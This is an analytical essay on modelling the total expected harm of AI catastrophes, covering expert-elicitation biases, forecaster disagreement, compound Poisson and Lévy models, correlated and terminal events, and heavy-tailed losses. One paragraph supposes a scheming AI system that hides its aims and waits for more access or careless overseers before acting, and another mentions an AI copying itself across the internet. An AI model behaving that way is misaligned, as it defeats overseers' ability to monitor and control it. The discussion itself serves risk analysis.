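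The drift towards equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment. The shortened trees had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. Someone who began at 25% and adjusted too little towards 46.8% would have ended between the two, but all three groups gave "other" less than 25%. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this neglect. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Asking experts to list possible residual catastrophes before giving a number should help if they simply haven't thought of them, but less if they trust the list they were given too much.

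Psychologists call this drift towards equal shares partition dependence. It seems to be real but weaker than the first studies suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 participants and described the replication as mostly successful, with smaller effects that depended on the context. Giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't avoid the problem, since *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* found the same bias in people's lower and upper probabilities.

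Drift towards equal shares usually pushes up estimates for rare catastrophes. On the five-level scale of the 272-expert survey, an equal split would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the survey's highest average of 21.5%. That doesn't show that the experts were biased, but an expert who believed the chance was 2% and drifted a fifth of the way towards an equal split would have answered 5.6%. The organisers could test for this by giving some experts a scale with more levels below catastrophe and checking whether they give catastrophe a lower probability.

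*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a model that could help to correct the bias. It treats a judged probability as a weighted mixture of a person's real support for an event and an equal share. In a simple version,

judged probability = w × underlying probability + (1 − w) / K.

Suppose an expert gives military escalation a 9% chance of being the next AI catastrophe when choosing among four classes, and 14% when the only choices are "military escalation" and "anything else". The equal share (one divided by the number of choices) rose from 25% to 50% and the answer rose by five points, so the equal share's weight, 1 − w, is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The equal share contributed 0.2 × 25%, or 5 of the original 9 points. The other 4 points are 0.8 times the underlying probability, so that probability is 5%, lower than either answer. The calculation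 assumes that w is the same for both questions, so an analyst shouldn't rely on one pair of answers. It would be safer to give different experts different lists and publish how far the results vary.

Wording also affects estimates of the overall chance of AI catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about such an outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, although the broader question includes every outcome covered by the narrower one.

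### How far apart forecasters are

Forecasters disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, these are rates of about 0.0016 and 0.00028 a year. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

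The institute later brought together two small groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, who spent weeks reading and debating. According to its 2024 report, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics', so a lack of discussion can't be the main reason they disagree.

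The highest figure in the 272-expert survey, for dangerous capabilities, is roughly 0.05 catastrophes a year, about 175 times the superforecasters' rate. But the survey's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, whereas the tournament's was about 800 million deaths. Much of the difference may therefore come from how each defined a catastrophe, so an analyst shouldn't average the two figures.

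When both groups are forecasting the same event, the method of averaging matters. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average is right for a sum of expected harm if the analyst trusts both groups equally, because the expected harm of a class is proportional to its frequency. However, it would barely change if the sceptics lowered their figure to zero. Reporting only the 10% also hides that it matches neither group's view. Calculating the total once with each group's figure and publishing both results would be more informative.

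## Adding the classes, and allowing for links between them

Expected yearly harm is easy to calculate once every class has a frequency and a mean loss, but few analysts of AI risk have got that far. Murray and colleagues wanted a "total risk" number to compare with the level of risk that decision-makers will tolerate. But they found that experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they had to give up breadth.

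An analyst with figures for every class must still choose a model of how catastrophes follow one another. This choice often doesn't affect the expected harm, but it can considerably change the variance and the chance of several disasters in one year.

### At most one catastrophe

In the simplest model, a period contains one catastrophe or none. Each class has a probability p, and its losses have a mean ξ and a variance σ². The probabilities can't sum to more than 100%, and whatever they leave over is the chance that nothing happens. The expected loss is

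mean = p₁ξ₁ + p₂ξ₂ + … , with one term for each class.

The average squared loss within a class is σ² + ξ², the variance plus the square of the mean. Weighting these by the probabilities and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

variance = p₁(σ₁² + ξ₁²) + p₂(σ₂² + ξ₂²) + … − mean².

This model suits outcomes that exclude one another, such as human extinction and a permanent dictatorship, and questions about which catastrophe will come next. Murray and colleagues use the same logic on a small scale in their "CHOICE" gate. A hacking gang can smuggle stolen data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but it won't do both because of the risk of exposure. If 70% of gangs choose the network and succeed 40% of the time, while the rest choose an insider and succeed 60% of the time, the overall chance of success is 28% + 18% = 46%.

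The model can't describe the flood-prone town, which has two hailstorms a year. It also doesn't fit the survey of 272 experts, in which the chances of catastrophe from the separate risks add up to well over 100%.

### Catastrophes that can recur

The compound Poisson model allows any number of events, and it follows from the one-catastrophe model. Cut the year into n intervals so short that two events practically never fall in the same one. Each interval then has a probability λ/n of containing an event, a mean loss of λξ/n, and a variance of (λ/n)(σ² + ξ²) − (λξ/n)². If the intervals are independent, their means and variances add up. Over n intervals the mean is λξ and the variance is λ(σ² + ξ²) − (λξ)²/n. As the intervals get shorter, n grows and the last term disappears. For several independent classes, therefore,

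expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …

variance of the yearly loss = λ₁(σ₁² + ξ₁²) + λ₂(σ₂² + ξ₂²) + …

The λσ² in each term comes from not knowing how large the events will be, and the λξ² from not knowing how many there will be. Because of the λξ², yearly losses would vary even if every event caused the same loss.

Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, give a more general version known as Wald's formulas, which works for counts that don't follow a Poisson distribution:

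variance = (mean count × σ²) + (variance of the count × ξ²).

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, which gives the formula above again. Wald's formulas assume that the losses are independent draws from one distribution and that their sizes don't depend on how many events occur. Awiszus and colleagues warn that the standard assumptions fail for cyber risk, where threats change quickly and one incident can hit many firms at once. They still accept the approach as a first approximation for cyber risks that don't spread by contagion. AI catastrophes probably fit the assumptions no better than cyber risks do.

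Equation 12 in Carpenter and colleagues' paper, which gives the variance, has ξ where it should have ξ². ξ is in dollars and σ² is in squared dollars, so the two can't be added. The paper's appendix has the correct version.

### Three classes added up

An invented example has three classes of AI catastrophe, with losses measured in billions of dollars. Losses in each class follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are the most common and the standard deviation σ equals the mean ξ, so σ² + ξ² = 2ξ².

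| Class | Events per year | Mean loss | Expected yearly loss | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| Biological | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Total | 0.056 | – | 16 | 210,040 |

The expected loss is $16 billion a year. The standard deviation is the square root of 210,040, or about $458 billion, nearly 29 times the mean. Loss of control causes one event in 56 but accounts for 63% of the mean and 95% of the variance. Cyber catastrophes make up 89% of the events and 0.02% of the variance. Further analysis should therefore focus on loss of control, although this rarest class also has the least evidence. These figures assume exponential losses, and the variance could be infinite if losses are heavy-tailed.

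The misprinted formula would give a variance of 105,036, half the correct figure. Using the one-catastrophe model would change the result far less. It subtracts the squared mean, 256, which lowers the standard deviation from $458.3 billion to $458.0 billion. The two models give similar results because the chance of two or more events in a year is only 0.15%. Over a century, with 5.6 expected events, the one-catastrophe model would be useless unless the first event ended the process.

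### Adding up bad years

Insurers and banks often want to know the loss in a bad year as well as the mean. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes the international Basel II banking rules for risks such as fraud and system failure. Under these rules, a bank had to add the bad-year losses of its separate risks unless it could convince its supervisor that it understood how they were correlated. Adding them is equivalent to assuming that the yearly losses rise and fall in perfect step. This is usually cautious, because the separate risks seldom all have their worst year together. Banks that modelled the correlations often got a figure about 20% lower.

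With rare catastrophes, however, adding the bad-year losses can give a figure that is far too low. In the three-class example, the 1-in-200 loss for cyber catastrophes alone is about $47 billion. It is zero for biological catastrophes, because the chance of one in a given year is just under 1 in 200, and also zero for loss of control, so the three figures add up to about $47 billion. But the chance that at least one of the two rarer classes has an event is about 0.6%, which is more than 1 in 200. The 1-in-200 loss for all three classes together is therefore much higher, at about $216 billion, which a regulator could not tell from separate reports on each class.

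### The Lévy process version

Carpenter and colleagues place the compound Poisson model in a larger family called Lévy processes. These are quantities that change at random over time, with independent changes in separate periods and the same distribution of changes in periods of equal length. For each class, they write

position at time t = steady trend + small continuous fluctuations − all catastrophic losses so far.

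The trend might represent a gradual rise in fraud, and the fluctuations its ordinary ups and downs. Separating these from the sudden losses lets analysts study catastrophes on their own. Dark speculation leaves out the gradual part by design, so the resulting total covers only sudden harm. If AI also caused $20 billion of gradual harm a year, the true expected loss in the example would be $36 billion instead of $16 billion.

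To get from single classes to total risk, Carpenter and colleagues rely on the claim that any finite sum of Lévy processes is itself a Lévy process. That holds if the classes are independent, but not in general. Suppose every attack on a power grid inspires an attack on a water supply exactly one year later. The water attacks, taken alone, arrive as randomly as the grid attacks, but anyone who saw last year's grid attacks knows the dates of this year's water attacks. Future changes in the total therefore depend on its past, which can't happen in a Lévy process.

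They also suggest that random arrivals may be a good model of a scheming AI system, one that hides its aims from its overseers, because such a system would avoid revealing when it will act. This seems doubtful, because a system that wanted to succeed might well wait until it had more access or its overseers had become careless, and the danger would then grow with time.

### Disjoint classes with a shared cause

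Disjoint classes aren't necessarily independent. Two classes are independent if learning of an event in one doesn't change the chance of an event in the other. In the one-catastrophe model, disjoint classes are never independent, since a cyber catastrophe rules out a biological one. In the recurring model, they may or may not be independent. Cyber and biological catastrophes can be separate events and still become more common in the same years, for example because criminals have obtained a powerful model without safeguards.

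Awiszus and colleagues call risks with a common source like this "systematic" and model them with a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate is itself random. In a simple version, a hidden state multiplies all three rates in the example by the same number. In 90% of years, safeguards work well and the multiplier is 0.5. In the other 10%, safeguards fail and the multiplier is 5.5. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, so the average rates don't change.

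| | Fixed rates | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Standard deviation | $458.3 billion | $458.9 billion |
| Chance of at least one event in a year | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Chance of two or more events in a year | 0.15% | 0.42% |

The hidden state hardly changes the variance, adding only 576 to 210,040. The added amount is the variance of the multiplier, 2.25, times the squared mean loss, 256. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* reports a similar result for banks, where even perfectly linked event counts create only a weak link between the yearly losses of two risks. The size of a few large losses affects the total much more than the number of events does.

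But the chance of two or more catastrophes in a year almost triples. That matters to a government with one set of emergency services, and it can't be seen in the mean or the standard deviation. The first catastrophe is also evidence about the hidden state. After a year with at least one event, the probability that safeguards have failed rises from 10% to 52%. If safeguards stay in the same state the following year, the expected number of events that year is 0.17, three times the usual figure. Awiszus and colleagues cite statistical evidence that the numbers of cyberattacks in different periods are correlated in this way.

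A hidden state can also change the mean if it affects how severe the events are. Suppose the loss per event in the example is 10% below its average in good years and 90% above it in bad ones. Frequency and severity averaged over years are unchanged, so multiplying them still gives $16 billion. The correct mean is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 16) + 0.1 × (5.5 × 1.9 × 16) = $23.2 billion, because most of the events happen in the years when they do the most damage. An analyst can avoid the error by averaging severity over events instead of years. The tail of the total loss changes too. In a numerical experiment with insurance claims, *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) found that a positive link between the number of claims and their size lengthens it.

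Estimates can share a cause of error in much the same way. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests understate what AI models can do, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

### One event that hits several classes

A single event may also strike several targets at once. In the earlier example of overlapping classes, 0.02 attacks a year hit both transport (0.06 in all) and power (0.05 in all). *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* calls these shared events common shocks. The covariance between the two yearly counts, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals the rate of the shared events, and their correlation is

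shared rate / √(first rate × second rate) = 0.02 / √(0.06 × 0.05) ≈ 0.37.

To avoid double counting, an analyst might split the $50 billion cost of each double failure equally between transport and power. This would give the correct mean of $1.5 billion a year. If every attack of a given kind costs exactly its average, the variance would be 13.5 for transport and 15.5 for power, for a total of 29, but the true variance is 54. The total is too low because treating the classes as independent assumes that the two halves of each double failure happen at different times.

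Putting the double failures in their own class solves the problem. The three resulting classes are disjoint and, if the attacks have no other link, independent, so the ordinary formula gives 0.04 × 5² + 0.03 × 10² + 0.02 × 50² = 54. This is another reason, besides budgets, to give large overlaps a separate class.

With many targets, there would be too many overlaps to list. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement, in which each shared event has one underlying size and each participant's loss is that size multiplied by its exposure. A flaw in a widely used AI model might work like this, and each industry's loss would depend on how heavily it uses the model. The analyst then needs one exposure figure for each industry and one loss distribution for the flaw.

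### Cascades and clusters

Hidden states and common shocks affect several classes from outside, whereas in a cascade one catastrophe causes another. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of damage to power grids and transport that spreads to financial markets, and they concede that real catastrophes are more likely to be linked in this way than to occur independently.

In the three-class example, suppose that 2% of cyber catastrophes disable a laboratory's safety systems and release a pathogen. That produces 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 biological catastrophes a year, with an expected loss of $1 billion. The total stays at $16 billion if the experts included such accidents when they gave biological catastrophes a frequency of 0.005, and rises to $17 billion if they considered only deliberate attacks. In both cases, preventing all cyber catastrophes would save $2 billion a year, twice the figure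 in the cyber line of the table.

Events can also trigger others in their own class. Carpenter and colleagues mention a series of attacks after someone discovers a new software weakness. Statisticians call such arrivals self-exciting. If each event directly triggers m others on average, and m is below 1, the expected total, counting the original event, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), or two events when m = 0.5.

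A frequency taken from past records already includes triggered events. If cyber catastrophes happen 0.05 times a year and m = 0.5, 0.025 a year are original attacks, and the expected loss is still $1 billion a year. But clustering raises the variance. Over long periods, the variance of a self-exciting count is 1/(1 − m)² times its mean, or four times the mean here. Wald's formula then gives a yearly variance of 0.05 × 400 + 0.2 × 400 = 100 for the cyber class, compared with 40 for independent attacks. Clustering also makes prevention more valuable, because stopping one original attack prevents two attacks on average, including the original.

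As m approaches 1, the expected number of events grows without limit and the formula stops working. Something must eventually halt the spread, such as a software patch or a shortage of new victims, and the size of the outbreak depends on when that happens. Awiszus and colleagues therefore treat contagion, which they call "systemic" risk, as a separate problem. For malicious software that copies itself between computers, they recommend models of epidemics on networks, which account for who is connected to whom. They also recommend game theory for how attackers and defenders respond to one another. Modelling an AI system that copied itself across the internet would probably require both.

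### Events that end the process

The compound Poisson model assumes that the world carries on after each event much as before. Human extinction would end every other class as well. If terminal events have a combined rate Λ, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−ΛT), and another class with rate λ has an expected number of events of

λ × (1 − e^(−ΛT)) / Λ, instead of λ × T.

Over one year, the chance that a terminal event prevents later losses makes almost no difference. Over a century without terminal events, the cyber and biological classes in the example would cost $600 billion. If every loss-of-control event is terminal and these occur at a rate of 0.001 a year, the figure falls by 5% to $571 billion. At a terminal rate of 0.02 a year, it would fall to $259 billion.

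So a higher risk of extinction makes the expected losses from pandemics and cyberattacks look smaller. If an analyst lists extinction separately without assigning it a loss, the total expected loss misleadingly falls as extinction becomes more likely. The analyst can avoid this by stating the yearly loss for a world in which no terminal event has happened and giving the rate of terminal events beside it.

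If there are several terminal classes, whichever comes first rules out the others, which leads back to the one-catastrophe model. The probability that a class with rate λ ends the process within T years is

(λ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−ΛT)).

If extinction has a rate of 0.001 a year and permanent dictatorship a rate of 0.002, their probabilities over a century are 8.6% and 17.3%. Calculating each in isolation gives 9.5% and 18.1%, which are slightly too high because they include futures in which the other outcome came first.

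Some events can happen only once but don't prevent other kinds of events. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, suggest that a climate catastrophe may be one of these, while a pandemic or an act of nuclear terrorism could recur. The expected number of times a one-off event happens over T years is 1 − e^(−λT), which never exceeds one.

### Losses that compound

Adding losses in dollars also assumes that the second catastrophe destroys as much as it would have without the first. Martin and Pindyck instead assume that each catastrophe removes a share of whatever consumption is left. Two catastrophes that each destroy half then leave a quarter, whereas adding the two losses would leave nothing. Under their assumption, the sum overstates the physical damage from repeated large catastrophes. The sum could understate the damage if the first catastrophe weakens society's defences,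 for instance when a pathogen spreads while hospitals have no power.

The risk of other catastrophes has two opposite effects on the value of preventing the next one. It lowers future consumption, so the next one has less to destroy, but also makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Martin and Pindyck show that the second effect is larger if η, their measure of how much more a dollar matters to poorer people, is greater than 1.

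### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck conclude from this that if a government compares the cost and benefit of preventing each catastrophe separately, it can end up preventing too many, or the wrong ones.

In their simplest example, η is 2 and two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date, each halving consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one, and 60% to prevent both. Preventing either costs 35%, so each project passes the usual test on its own. But once society has given up 40% for the first, the further 20 points it would give up for the second are only a third of what it has left, which is less than 35%, so it should prevent only one.

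For the general rule, let w be the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe and τ the share that prevention actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

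Benefits add, but costs multiply because each new sacrifice falls on people who have already made the others. Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best can therefore fail. In one of the paper's examples, again with η = 2, preventing catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while catastrophes B and C are each worth three-eighths to prevent and cost a fifth. Preventing only A scores 1.33, which beats preventing only B or only C. But preventing all three scores 1.37, and preventing only B and C scores 1.41, the highest of all.

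Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them is worth more than it costs. But with η = 2, society should prevent all except climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, it should prevent only the virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. Higher values of η give more weight to rare, severe losses, and the climate catastrophe in their table is the rarest of the seven and among the most severe. Martin and Pindyck describe the inputs as speculative, so the results are not a guide to spending, but they show that the choice of threats to prevent can depend as much on a value judgement about poverty as on how often the threats occur.

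The ordinary test still works for each catastrophe separately if η is exactly 1, or if the projects are few and small compared with the economy. The second condition should cover measures against a $20 billion cyberattack in a large country. But many small projects can add up to a large one. If preventing each of a long list of minor catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should stop after preventing 17 of them when η = 2, and after six when η = 4.

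The rule also assumes that each catastrophe needs its own project, but one project may often reduce several AI risks. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, could reduce both biological attacks and loss of control. Martin and Pindyck handle such cases by splitting each class into the events that the policy would prevent and those it would not. They then merge the preventable events into a single class, adding their rates and mixing their loss distributions in proportion to those rates. If better protection halved both rates in the three-class example, the merged class would have 0.003 events a year and a mean loss of $2,500 billion. Its expected loss of $7.5 billion a year is the benefit to compare with the cost of protection, which society pays only once for both risks.

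## Why the mean, variance and tail of the losses are unknown

The three-class example assumed that every class had exponential losses and a known mean. Nobody has observed the shape of the loss distribution or its mean for any class of AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues call the moments and tails of such classes unknown, but "unknown" can mean at least five things, and more data would help with only some of them.

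| What "unknown" can mean | What more observations would do |
|---|---|
| The moment is infinite | The sample average never settles |
| The moment is finite, but samples usually miss it | Help, often very slowly |
| Nobody has observed any losses | Help at once, but only after a catastrophe |
| The distribution is changing | Help only while they are recent |
| The class is too vague to have a distribution | Nothing, until someone defines the class |

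A class can have several of these problems at once.

### When a Pareto loss has a mean

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define it by the chance that a loss Z exceeds an amount z:

P(Z > z) = (θ / z)^α, for any z above θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. If θ is $1 billion and α is 1, then 90% of losses fall between $1 billion and $10 billion, 9% between $10 billion and $100 billion, 0.9% between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and so on. Losses in each band are a tenth as likely as those in the band below but ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about $2.3 billion. There are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite.

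For other values of α, moving up one band multiplies the probability by 10^(−α) and the losses by 10. The contribution to the mean therefore changes by a factor of 10^(1 − α). The contributions shrink, and have a finite sum, only if α is above 1. Squared losses grow a hundredfold from band to band, so their contributions change by a factor of 10^(2 − α) and have a finite sum only if α is above 2. Integrating over all losses gives the exact values:

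mean = αθ / (α − 1), if α > 1;

variance = αθ² / [(α − 1)² × (α − 2)], if α > 2.

Between 1 and 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite.

Chen and Wang point out that simply dividing 1 by a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 gives a variable with an infinite mean. This variable has a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Published estimates of α for some natural disasters, nuclear accidents and cyber losses are below 1, which also implies an infinite mean.

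One such class is enough to make the total expected harm infinite, even if its events happen only once in a million years. Halving their frequency would leave the total infinite, so the total could no longer show whether a safety measure had helped.

### Averages that miss the largest losses

A finite mean can be almost as hard to work with as an infinite one. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 billion, the mean is $11 billion, but half of all losses are below $1.9 billion. The worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the mean, so the worst 0.1% of events, which each cost more than $534 billion, account for 0.001^(1/11), or 53%, of it.

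An analyst with 100 observed losses has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of having seen none of these events. The average loss in a record without one is typically no more than about $5 billion, less than half the true mean. If the record does include one, the estimate can easily be too high, because half of these events cost more than $1 trillion, and a single $1 trillion loss adds $10 billion to an average over 100 losses.

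When the variance is finite, quadrupling the data halves the typical error of an average. For a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/α), where n is the number of observations. Halving it takes eight times as much data if α = 1.5, and 2,048 times as much if α = 1.1.

Chen and Wang warn that finite sample figures can't rule out infinite moments in the underlying distribution, because any list of losses has a finite average and variance. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) apply one check to wars by dividing the largest loss by the sum of all losses and tracking the ratio as the record grows. The ratio tends to zero if the mean is finite, and the same ratio for squared losses tends to zero if the second moment is finite. In their illustration with a Pareto distribution of index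 1.5, the first ratio approaches zero and the second keeps jumping. But the check needs a long record, because after one catastrophe the largest loss is 100% of the total whatever the distribution.

### A heavy tail in the three-class example

In the three-class example, the standard deviation of the yearly loss depends heavily on a tail that nobody can check. The example assumes that loss of control happens 0.001 times a year, with a mean loss of $10 trillion. Suppose its losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the same mean, which makes the smallest possible loss $3.3 trillion. The total expected yearly loss across the three classes is still $16 billion, but the standard deviation rises from about $458 billion to infinity.

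The median loss from an event falls from $6.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion, but an event becomes about 134 times as likely to cost more than $100 trillion. The 1-in-200 yearly loss rises by only about 2%, because almost every loss-of-control event was already far above it.

Losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, so an analyst can cap them to avoid an infinite variance, but then has to decide what to do with the probability of losses above the cap. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes two common methods. Truncation treats larger losses as impossible and spreads their probability over the smaller ones. An absorbing barrier counts every larger loss as equal to the cap.

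| Loss-of-control losses | Expected yearly loss, all classes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $16.0 billion | $458 billion |
| Pareto, no cap | $16.0 billion | Infinite |
| Pareto, truncated at $500 trillion | $15.2 billion | $620 billion |
| Pareto, barrier at $500 trillion | $15.5 billion | $720 billion |
| Pareto, truncated at $5,000 trillion | $15.7 billion | $1.1 trillion |
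| Pareto, barrier at $5,000 trillion | $15.8 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The cap makes every moment finite, but the standard deviation depends on where the analyst sets the cap. With a cap of $500 trillion, a quarter of the total variance comes from events that reach it, which happen about once in 1.8 million years, too rarely for any record to confirm the rate.

The right cap also depends on how harm is measured. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the Department of Transportation's figure, about 35 million deaths would reach a cap of $500 trillion, so that cap would be too low. A cap of $5,000 trillion would probably be too high for an analyst who counts only lost property and income.

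*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), adapting older work on insurance, lists a bounded maximum loss among the usual conditions for insuring a risk, along with the ability to assess probability and severity. Insurers can set their own bound by writing a limit into the contract, but this caps only what the insurer pays. Victims bear the rest of the loss, which still counts toward total expected harm. Limits also do not always protect the insurer. Powers (2010), in *Infinite-mean losses*, finds that policy limits cannot rule out infinite means, and Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts exposed to the same source of risk.

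### A limit that no event has reached

War deaths can't exceed the world's population, so their mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the deaths to today's population. The tail was so heavy that the mean looked infinite. No conflict had killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time, so all the data lay far below the limit. In that range, a distribution that stops at the limit looks practically the same as one that continues forever.

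Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If H is the limit and L a much smaller starting point, a death toll Y becomes

Z = L − H × log[(H − Y) / (H − L)].

The formula barely changes small tolls but sharply increases large ones. A war that kills 19% of humanity counts as 21%, one that kills half counts as 69%, and one that kills 99% counts as 461%. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power-law tail to the transformed figures, then reversed the formula to calculate the "shadow" mean, which is not visible in the raw data.

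For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the scaled figures, the sample mean was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, so a simple average of past wars would miss about half of the expected deaths. The shadow standard deviation was 308 million, three times the sample figure. Raising the population limit from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact limit mattered less than the heavy tail below it.

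The missing half comes from wars larger than any on record, so the estimate is right only if the pattern among known wars continues up to billions of deaths. Something such as the collapse of the armies might end a war before it killed that many people, or nuclear weapons might make the largest wars more likely than the old pattern suggests. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the same method for pandemics, which also have a long history. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to extrapolate.

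### How uncertainty about a parameter thickens the tail

Without a sample, the analyst has to estimate the parameters by judgement, and uncertainty about them changes the shape of the loss distribution. Suppose two equally credible experts agree that the cost of a loss-of-control event is exponentially distributed, but one puts the mean at $1 trillion and the other at $19 trillion. Averaging their distributions gives a mean of $10 trillion, but the chance that an event costs more than $100 trillion is 57 times what it would be if both experts had put the mean at $10 trillion, because nearly all of that chance comes from the second expert's distribution.

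*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) shows the same effect for the normal distribution, which has very thin tails. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is known to be 1, the chance of a value above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the chance is about 1 in 4,700, and almost all of it comes from the 1.5 case.

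With more than two possible values, the result can be a power law. Taleb and Cirillo work with the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If an analyst's uncertainty about the precision follows a gamma distribution with shape a, a common choice for positive quantities, averaging over it turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom. The Student-t has power-law tails with index 2a, so its variance is infinite if a is 1 or less. The shape a is 1 or less when the standard deviation of the analyst's uncertainty is at least as large as the estimated precision.

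Exponential losses give a simpler formula. Let ν be the rate at which the chance of larger losses falls, so that P(Z > z) = e^(−νz) and the mean loss is 1/ν. If ν has a gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1/b, averaging over ν gives

P(Z > z) = [b / (b + z)]^a.

This is a version of the Pareto distribution with tail index a. If an analyst is sure that losses are exponential, but their estimate of ν has a standard deviation of about 82% of its value, the tail index is 1.5, as in the example above.

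A few observations wouldn't remove the problem. If an analyst starts with a standard "know-nothing" prior for ν, with density proportional to 1/ν, and then sees n losses, the prediction for the next loss has a tail index of n. The predicted mean is therefore infinite after one loss, and the variance is still infinite after two, even though the analyst is certain that the losses are exponential. The economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known theorem about climate policy on this kind of effect.

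But parameter uncertainty doesn't always make moments infinite. Taleb and Cirillo first derive a lognormal distribution for the precision, then replace it with a gamma because the mathematics is easier. That replacement makes the variance infinite. With a lognormal precision, the losses still have thicker tails than a normal distribution, but every moment is finite. Extreme losses come from very low precision, at the left end of the distribution, where the gamma has more probability than the lognormal. Taleb and Cirillo are therefore wrong to call the gamma a lower bound on the grounds that the lognormal has the heavier right tail.

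They argue more broadly that estimates of error are themselves uncertain, as are estimates of that uncertainty, and so on. Suppose the standard deviation may be 10% too high or too low, and each further estimate of error may be off by the same proportion. With five such layers, a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is 146 times as likely as under a normal distribution. (The captions of the paper's two tables, for errors of 10% and 1%, are swapped.) In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) had claimed that nested errors of this kind always produce fat tails, and that even tiny errors can make higher moments infinite if the layers never end.

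That last step depends on the errors not shrinking from one layer to the next. In one of the 2019 paper's cases, the first error is 20% and each later one is 90% of the one before. The variance then rises by only 23%, however many layers there are. The tails are thicker than a normal distribution's, but the moments are finite. An analyst should therefore expect thicker tails whenever the parameters are uncertain, but whether the mean or variance is infinite depends on how much probability the analyst gives to extreme parameter values, and there are no data on AI catastrophes to settle that.

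### What the dark speculation model assumes

Carpenter and colleagues write that their model assumes only that each loss distribution has a finite mean. They also write that a moment-generating function gives the distributions' moments. This function is the average of e^(sZ), where Z is the loss and s is a number near zero. Its slope at s = 0 is the mean loss, and its second derivative there is the average squared loss.

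The second assumption rules out every heavy-tailed distribution, although the paper calls the tails unknown. For any positive s, e^(sZ) grows exponentially with the loss, so its average is finite only if large losses become rare at least exponentially fast. Pareto losses don't become rare that fast, whatever their index, and neither do lognormal losses, even though all their moments are finite. The assumption also conflicts with a remark in the appendix that tail properties might be expressed as moments of a stable distribution, because every stable distribution except the normal has an infinite variance.

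Carpenter and colleagues also say that their framework can handle distributions with "massive extrema". Lévy processes in general can, because they allow jumps of any distribution, but the proofs as written don't cover such distributions.

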